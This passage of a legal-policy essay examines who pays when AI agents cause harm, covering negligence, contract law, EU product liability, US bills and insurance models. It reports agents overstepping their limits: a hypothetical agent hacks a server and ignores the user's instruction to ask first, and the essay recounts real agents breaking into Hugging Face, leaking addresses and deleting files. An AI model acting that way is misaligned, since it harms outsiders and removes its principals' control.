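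Dickinson Wright's summary of the law, "if you use the tool, you own what the tool does", is roughly right for contracts but too simple for accidents. If a ladder falls on someone, its owner normally has to pay only if the injured person can show that the owner was careless.

### What a victim has to prove

The most common claim for accidental damage is negligence, which is based on carelessness that causes harm. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from a working group of Singapore lawyers, sets out the elements. The defendant must have owed the victim a duty of care and fallen below the standard of a reasonable person in its position. That failure must have caused a reasonably foreseeable kind of loss.

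The woman's claim against the hearing-aid company is fairly strong. The company held her address, so it plainly owed her some care, and a court could well find that it was careless to let an agent send addresses out without a check. *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn't disappear*, a TechRadar article by an employee of a security vendor, argues that giving an agent more access than its task requires may itself be evidence of carelessness.

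The company might reply that nobody could have watched 20,000 actions. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told a Senate hearing that agents' speed and volume often make detailed human supervision impossible (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). But this also helps the woman, because if the company knew that nobody could supervise the agent closely, it had more reason to limit what the agent could send.

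Unpredictable behaviour is a weaker defence than it first appears, because liability generally depends on whether the defendant could have foreseen the type of harm, not the exact way it came about. IMDA gives the example of a company whose trading agent steals money from other people's accounts. The company may not have foreseen theft, but it could foresee that a trading agent might cause financial loss. For the same reason, showing that nobody at the hearing-aid company foresaw the matching rule wouldn't help its defence.

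Some members of the working group argued that anyone who builds or uses an agent has accepted the risk of unexpected behavior, because everyone now knows that agents behave unexpectedly. This argument is too broad, because it would make every harm foreseeable. The group noted that foreseeability would remain a problem unless the claimant could point to a defined type of harm.

Causation is the most expensive element to prove. The developer may hold the training data and the deployer may hold the permissions and the transcript, while the woman has none of these. Most of the working group thought existing law could deal with many cases, but the group also expected claimants to face significant practical difficulties. Its members, who didn't speak for their employers, included academics, lawyers in private practice, and employees of OpenAI, Meta and Google.

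In Europe, data-protection law makes it easier for the woman to get compensation. Under Article 82 of the General Data Protection Regulation, she can claim for distress as well as financial loss. She has to show that the company broke the regulation and that this harmed her. The company then avoids liability only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible. No such rule would help someone whose business closed for a day because an agent deleted its bookings.

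### When agents make contracts

Most American states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which a contract made by software can bind a company even if no person reviewed it. Courts can sometimes undo a contract if one side made a mistake and the other side knew about it, but it is unclear whose knowledge counts when software makes the deal.

Singapore's highest court considered this question in Quoine v B2C2 in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with its own software. Quoine failed to update some security credentials and lost access to outside market prices. As a result, B2C2's program sold Ethereum for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

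The majority looked at what B2C2's programmer knew when he wrote the software. He had included an extreme fallback price in case market data ran out, but he didn't know that a trading partner would accept it by mistake. The majority therefore held that the trades were binding. The dissenting judge would have asked whether a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have recognised a gross error.

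Both companies' programs were deterministic, so they always responded to the same inputs in the same way. The programmer's knowledge was therefore a reasonable substitute for knowledge of the trades, but this substitution works poorly when an agent chooses its own steps months after anyone wrote or trained the software.

Suppose a supplier mistakenly lists a £250 box of batteries at £1, and the hearing-aid company's agent orders 400 boxes. The nearest thing to a programmer is the AI company that trained the model, which has never heard of the supplier. If only the AI company's knowledge matters, nobody would count as having known about the mistake, and the hearing-aid company would get £100,000 of batteries for £400. On a strict reading of the majority's test, a court would ignore even a line in the transcript where the agent notes that the price must be an error and decides to order before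 someone corrects it. That line should be given some weight, although IMDA warns that an agent's stated reasoning may not accurately explain what it did.

The minority's test gives a better answer here, since any reasonable buyer would have noticed that a price 250 times too low was wrong. Its drawback is that the outcome is uncertain when the error is smaller. A court could spend days deciding whether a reasonable buyer would have noticed a price that was 30% too low.

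Companies can avoid some of these disputes by agreeing on a cancellation period. IMDA suggests that a company whose staff review an agent's purchases once a week could negotiate a right to reverse them within a week. A few extra days would be safer, because staff would not review a purchase made just after one review until the next, when the right would be expiring.

### An agent hacks a server to book a class

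The main example in IMDA's paper shows how a negligence claim can fail even when the harm is serious. Alice uses an AI personal assistant from Company Y, whose terms warn that the agent may act unexpectedly and that users remain responsible for what it does. She tells the agent to ask her before doing anything sensitive or high-impact, and asks it to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight.

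The agent needs Alice's details, which are in a document stored with a cloud company whose service is down for maintenance. The agent breaks into the company's servers to get them, causing more downtime and accidentally making other customers' documents public. Some of those customers lose money to identity theft. The agent's recorded reasoning shows that it would normally have asked Alice first, but she was asleep and the class might have filled up.

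| Party | What reasonable care might have included | Difficulty for the claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts; disclosing its weaknesses | It had no direct relationship with the victims |
| Maker of the browser tool | Perhaps blocking websites known to be harmful | The tool worked as intended |
| Company Y | Testing the agent; providing approvals; disclosing remaining risks | The victims are strangers to it too, and it warned its users |
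| Alice | Giving clear limits and perhaps monitoring the agent | She told the agent to ask, and she was asleep |
| Cloud company | Normal security measures | It had them, and is itself a victim |

The developer and Company Y may not have owed the victims a duty of care. Singapore law requires a sufficiently close relationship between the parties, and the courts are reluctant to recognise a duty to the whole world. The kind of loss may also be too remote, because breaking into a server to book a class is extreme. The working group accepted that everyone might have taken reasonable care, in which case the victims could be left with their losses.

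Company Y looks more exposed to liability than the others. People often book things at midnight, so the company could foresee that its agent would need permission while the user slept. It needed a rule for unanswered requests that would apply even if the agent disobeyed Alice's prompt.

The argument about remoteness has also weakened since the paper came out in May 2026. OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic later reported three cases of its own. A developer can no longer easily claim that it never imagined an agent would hack a server to complete a task. Foreseeability depends on what has already happened in the industry, so the first victims of a new kind of failure tend to have the weakest claims.

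### How the European Union treats defective software

The victim of a defective product usually doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly covers software. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

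The directive suits agents better than the old law because it keeps manufacturers responsible after the sale. Under the old law, a manufacturer could defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product left the factory. Under the new directive, this defence fails if the defect came from an update under the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. For example, an AI company that replaces an agent's model with a dangerous one can't defend itself by showing that the previous model was safe.

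Suppose a man in Lyon pays for an agent to sort his family photographs, and it deletes 12,000 of them. If he presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The transcript would probably be the first thing he asked for. Missing logs could then shift the burden of proof in three situations:

- The maker has the logs but doesn't disclose them as ordered. The court must presume that the product was defective.
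- A law required the product to keep logs, and it couldn't. The directive's introduction gives this as an example of a breach of safety rules that leads to the same presumption.
- No logs exist and no law required them. The man can still ask the court to presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, but he must show that a defect is likely.

The maker can rebut any of these presumptions, though this may be hard without a log. With agents, the third situation is the most worrying, because the AI Act will require logs only for high-risk systems. A company with no duty to keep logs might decide it is safer not to, since they could contain embarrassing evidence. National courts will have to decide how readily to presume a defect in such cases.

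The directive covers less than its treatment of software suggests. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of data they don't use for work. Purely financial losses and breaches of privacy don't count by themselves. The directive wouldn't have helped PocketOS or the people who lost money to identity theft in the class-booking case, and the woman whose address leaked would need to show an injury. It also excludes open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

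### The American bills

American courts haven't settled whether AI software is a product. In Garcia v Character Technologies, a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company go ahead in 2025. The AI LEAD Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin, would settle the matter by classifying AI systems as products, according to Hawley's office in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*.

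The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, lets victims sue if they lose at least $5,000. But it generally applies only if someone gained access intentionally, and a company may not know that its agent has broken into anything.

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026 to close this gap. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss through hacking. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and they failed to implement reasonable safeguards. The federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop either group.

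It matters whose recklessness counts, because recklessness usually means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, and the law doesn't recognise an agent as having a state of mind. Hawley's own description, quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, is clearer. It would make users liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way", which focuses on the users' conduct.

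If such a law had been in force in July, OpenAI would have found it hard to avoid liability under it. It was testing its agents' ability to hack, so it knew they might be able to, and its on-call staff had seen them reach other parts of the network in June. The dispute would have been about whether its safeguards were reasonable. The hearing-aid company would not be liable under the bill because its agent didn't hack anyone.

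The bill had not become law by 9 November. It would have to be reintroduced if it failed to pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected more regulation of AI. On 7 October, a House Democrat also circulated a draft that would make it easier to sue AI developers (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed nearly the opposite in June 2025. Her bill would protect developers from liability for their software's mistakes if they disclosed how their systems work, unless they had acted recklessly or engaged in misconduct. Doctors, lawyers and other professionals who used the software would remain liable for errors in their work, according to The Independent's *AI companies could soon be protected from most lawsuits*. Disclosure helps professionals who can check the result,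 but it helps much less when an agent has taken thousands of actions they never saw.

### Contracts that pass the bill to the customer

Some AI companies already shift liability to their customers through their terms of service. Under Meta's terms for business customers, which took effect on 30 October 2026, a customer is "solely responsible" for the risks of the AI features, according to National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms*. A business accepts the terms by continuing to use Meta's products. Separate terms require a customer to cover Meta's losses and legal fees if someone makes a claim over the customer's use of Meta's business agents. Those terms also exclude Meta's liability for the customer's lost profits.

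OpenAI's terms for its ChatGPT Business Hub caused similar concern in November. Lawyers thought the first version could have made businesses give up unrelated claims against the company. Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns* reports that OpenAI said it hadn't intended this and changed the terms on 18 November. Businesses still release OpenAI from claims that arise from their own "Business Agent", essentially a chatbot for that business.

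A contract binds only the parties to it, so the woman could still sue both companies if the hearing-aid company had bought its agent on terms like Meta's. But if she won against the AI company, the hearing-aid company might have to pay the damages and the AI company's legal fees. The contract would cost her money only if the hearing-aid company went bankrupt.

The effect on safety may be worse than the effect on victims. The developer, unlike the customer, can improve the model, so a contract term that makes the customer pay for all the harm weakens the developer's reason to improve it. Singapore restricts such terms when they unfairly exclude liability, and the EU directive doesn't let a company use a contract to escape its liability to an injured person. These limits do little for a small company that accepts an agreement with another business because it has no realistic alternative.

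### Who should pay?

The main proposals differ in how much the victim must prove and in who pays for harm that nobody could reasonably have prevented.

| Rule | Who pays | What the victim must prove | Effect on care | Main unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Whoever was careless | Carelessness, cause and foreseeable harm | Strong if victims can prove carelessness | Some victims get nothing |
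| Strict liability | A company named by law | Harm and cause | Rewards whatever prevents harm | Careful companies pay too |
| Employer-style liability | The company the agent works for | That the agent acted wrongly in its work | Encourages deployers to restrict agents | Deployers may pay for developers' mistakes |
| Animal-law model | The owner, under stricter rules for dangerous systems | Who owns the system and how risky it is | Encourages control of risky systems | Wrong classification |
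| Compulsory insurance | An insurer, from premiums | Whatever the underlying rule requires | Good if premiums match the risk | Careful companies may subsidise careless ones |
| Legal personhood | The agent's own funds | That the agent caused the harm | Weak if the agent owns little | The people behind it may escape |

Strict liability appeals to victims because they don't have to find out what went wrong inside the agent. Some members of the Singapore group compared an agent that behaves unexpectedly to water escaping from a reservoir, for which a landowner can be liable without fault under the nineteenth-century case Rylands v Fletcher. Others objected that this rule covers dangerous things and that an AI office assistant isn't dangerous.

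Strict liability gives companies a reason to test their agents, despite another common objection, that it creates moral hazard. The Business Times argues that if careful and careless companies pay the same compensation, the incentive to test an agent properly disappears. But the compensation is the same only per accident, and testing can reduce the number of accidents. Suppose a company's agent harms four outsiders a year at £10,000 each, and £15,000 of testing a year would reduce that to one. Under strict liability, the company pays £40,000 a year if it doesn't test and £25,000, including the testing, if it does.

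Negligence could create a stronger incentive to test, but only if victims can prove their cases. If just one in four succeeds, the company expects to pay £10,000 without testing, which is less than the testing costs. IMDA's group expects claims about agents to be hard to prove, so the incentive argument seems to favour strict liability for harm to outsiders.

Better objections are that a company may avoid useful work if it faces unlimited claims, and that users may become careless if someone else always pays. IMDA mentions limiting strict liability to high-risk uses, capping the amount, or covering only losses within one or two "hops" of the agent. A cap on the amount seems fairer than a one-hop limit, which in the class-booking case might compensate the cloud company but not the customers whose documents leaked, who were least able to protect themselves.

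Employer-style liability would make a company pay for an agent's wrongful acts much as it pays for an employee's. The woman would only have to show that a clerk who merged records on such weak evidence would have been careless. She wouldn't need to know how the model worked or which manager was at fault. This rule fits the hearing-aid company well, since the company chose the task, benefited from the work and set the permissions.

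Employer-style liability is harder to apply when one company's agent hands work to another company's agent during a run. Employers can be liable even for acts they have forbidden, so Srinivasan overstates the requirement when she argues that this kind of liability fails here because no person authorised the specific actions. But she is right that someone has to decide which company counts as the employer, and that AB 316 doesn't say how several companies should divide the damages. She suggests, among other things, presuming that the developer of the coordinating agent bears primary responsibility unless it proves otherwise. She also wants the law to require a log of every handoff between agents, because courts can't apportion fault without one.

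Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes a Harvard group that borrows from medieval English law on animals to sort AI systems by how risky they are and whether someone can answer for them. A low-risk system with an owner is like a Pomeranian, and the owner pays for its mistakes. A high-risk system with an owner is like a pit bull and needs closer regulation. An open model that thousands of people have copied is like a fox, which society mostly tolerates. A high-risk system without an answerable owner is like a wolf, and the group wants regulation to keep such systems away from anything dangerous. Jordi Weinstock, a member of the group, proposes digital "dog tags" that identify an agent's owner and permissions.

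The model is easy to understand and rightly makes ownership as important as risk, but agents are hard to sort into its animal categories. The magazine uses OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face as an example of wolves, but OpenAI owned them, so by the group's own test they were escaped pit bulls. A general-purpose agent can also change category quickly if someone gives it a new password.

Neither ownership nor strict liability helps a victim if the owner has no money. Compulsory insurance would deal with this, as it does for cars. In October, a panel in Washington discussed a model based on the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accidents (Keith, 2026, *Panel*). Under that law, each nuclear operator buys private insurance, and all operators contribute to a shared fund if an accident costs more than that insurance covers. The law also caps their total liability.

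Insurers could improve safety by charging less to companies that use approval gates and keep good logs. But they need data on past accidents to set such prices, and companies have kept many incidents to themselves. If every company paid the same premium, careful companies would subsidise careless ones. Insurance also needs a rule about who is liable, so it can only supplement the other proposals.

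Legal personhood is meant for agents that nobody owns. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. They treat personhood as a set of rights and duties that society can grant separately, without deciding whether the agent is conscious. Their model is maritime law, which allows a court to arrest a ship and sell it to pay for damage when the owner is abroad or hidden. A court could similarly seize an agent's funds or order its software shut down.

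Ship arrest works partly because a ship is valuable, so its owner has a reason to defend it. No one has that reason to defend an agent with £50 in its account, and its operator can start a copy elsewhere. The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh probably owned nothing worth seizing. If legal personhood also shielded the people behind an agent, they could give risky work to agents with no money. Personhood might make sense as a last resort for agents that really have no owner, but victims should still be able to claim against anyone who can be found.

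When an outsider has a claim like the woman's, it is probably fairest for the deployer or its insurer to pay first and then recover a share from the developer if the model was at fault. IMDA's group considered a similar arrangement, in which one company pays compensation and seeks contributions from the others. The companies can pay for a long dispute about causes more easily than she can, and they have most of the evidence. This works only if contracts can't remove the deployer's right to recover. There is much less reason to replace negligence and contract law when the harm is between two large companies that negotiated their terms.

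### Ten seconds to take over

None of these rules defines when a human supervisor becomes responsible for an agent's mistake, but the law on automated driving does so for cars. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its motorway lane without the driver's constant attention. When such a system needs the driver to take over, it must warn them and normally keep driving for at least ten seconds before it begins to stop the car. It can act sooner in an emergency, such as a severe failure. If it can predict the problem, such as the end of a motorway, it must give the warning early enough to stop in time if the driver doesn't respond.

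At 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds. The car must record when the system was on, when it asked the driver to take over and when the driver did so, so that investigators can establish whether the driver or the system was in control at the moment of a crash.

The regulation sets technical requirements, while the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the legal consequences of a similar handover. While an approved car drives itself, the person in the driving seat is generally not guilty of an offence because of how it drives. This protection continues for a set period after the car asks her to take over. If she hasn't taken over when the period ends, she becomes responsible for the driving anyway. The period must be long enough for her to prepare, and the car must still remain safe if she doesn't respond. The government planned to bring the whole system into force in the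 second half of 2027.

Under a 2018 British law, the insurer of a self-driving car pays the injured person before anyone settles who was at fault. The insurer can then claim the money back from whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer.

Rafaela Vasquez had 0.2 seconds between the alarm and the crash in Tempe. The British protection wouldn't have covered her, because her job was to supervise a test car for the whole journey. But the Act shows that legislators can make a person's responsibility depend on whether she had enough time to respond.

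A similar rule for agents would protect a supervisor until she had received a clear warning and enough time to deal with it. Ten seconds would be far too short. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers typically took longer than that to judge a single prepared request, and someone who has to reconstruct what an agent did overnight might need an hour. Companies could measure how long their own staff need and set the period accordingly. Until the period ended, the agent would have to wait in a safe state, and the companies behind it would remain responsible.

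Such protection would have done little for OpenAI's on-call staff in June, who had an alert and plenty of time, but it would have helped the IT manager at the hearing-aid company more. A car signals for help when it detects that it can't continue, but her agent never detected that its matching rule was wrong, so it would never have given a warning. Under a rule like the British one, she would not have become responsible for the leak, and the company that supplied the agent would have had to explain why its system gave no warning.
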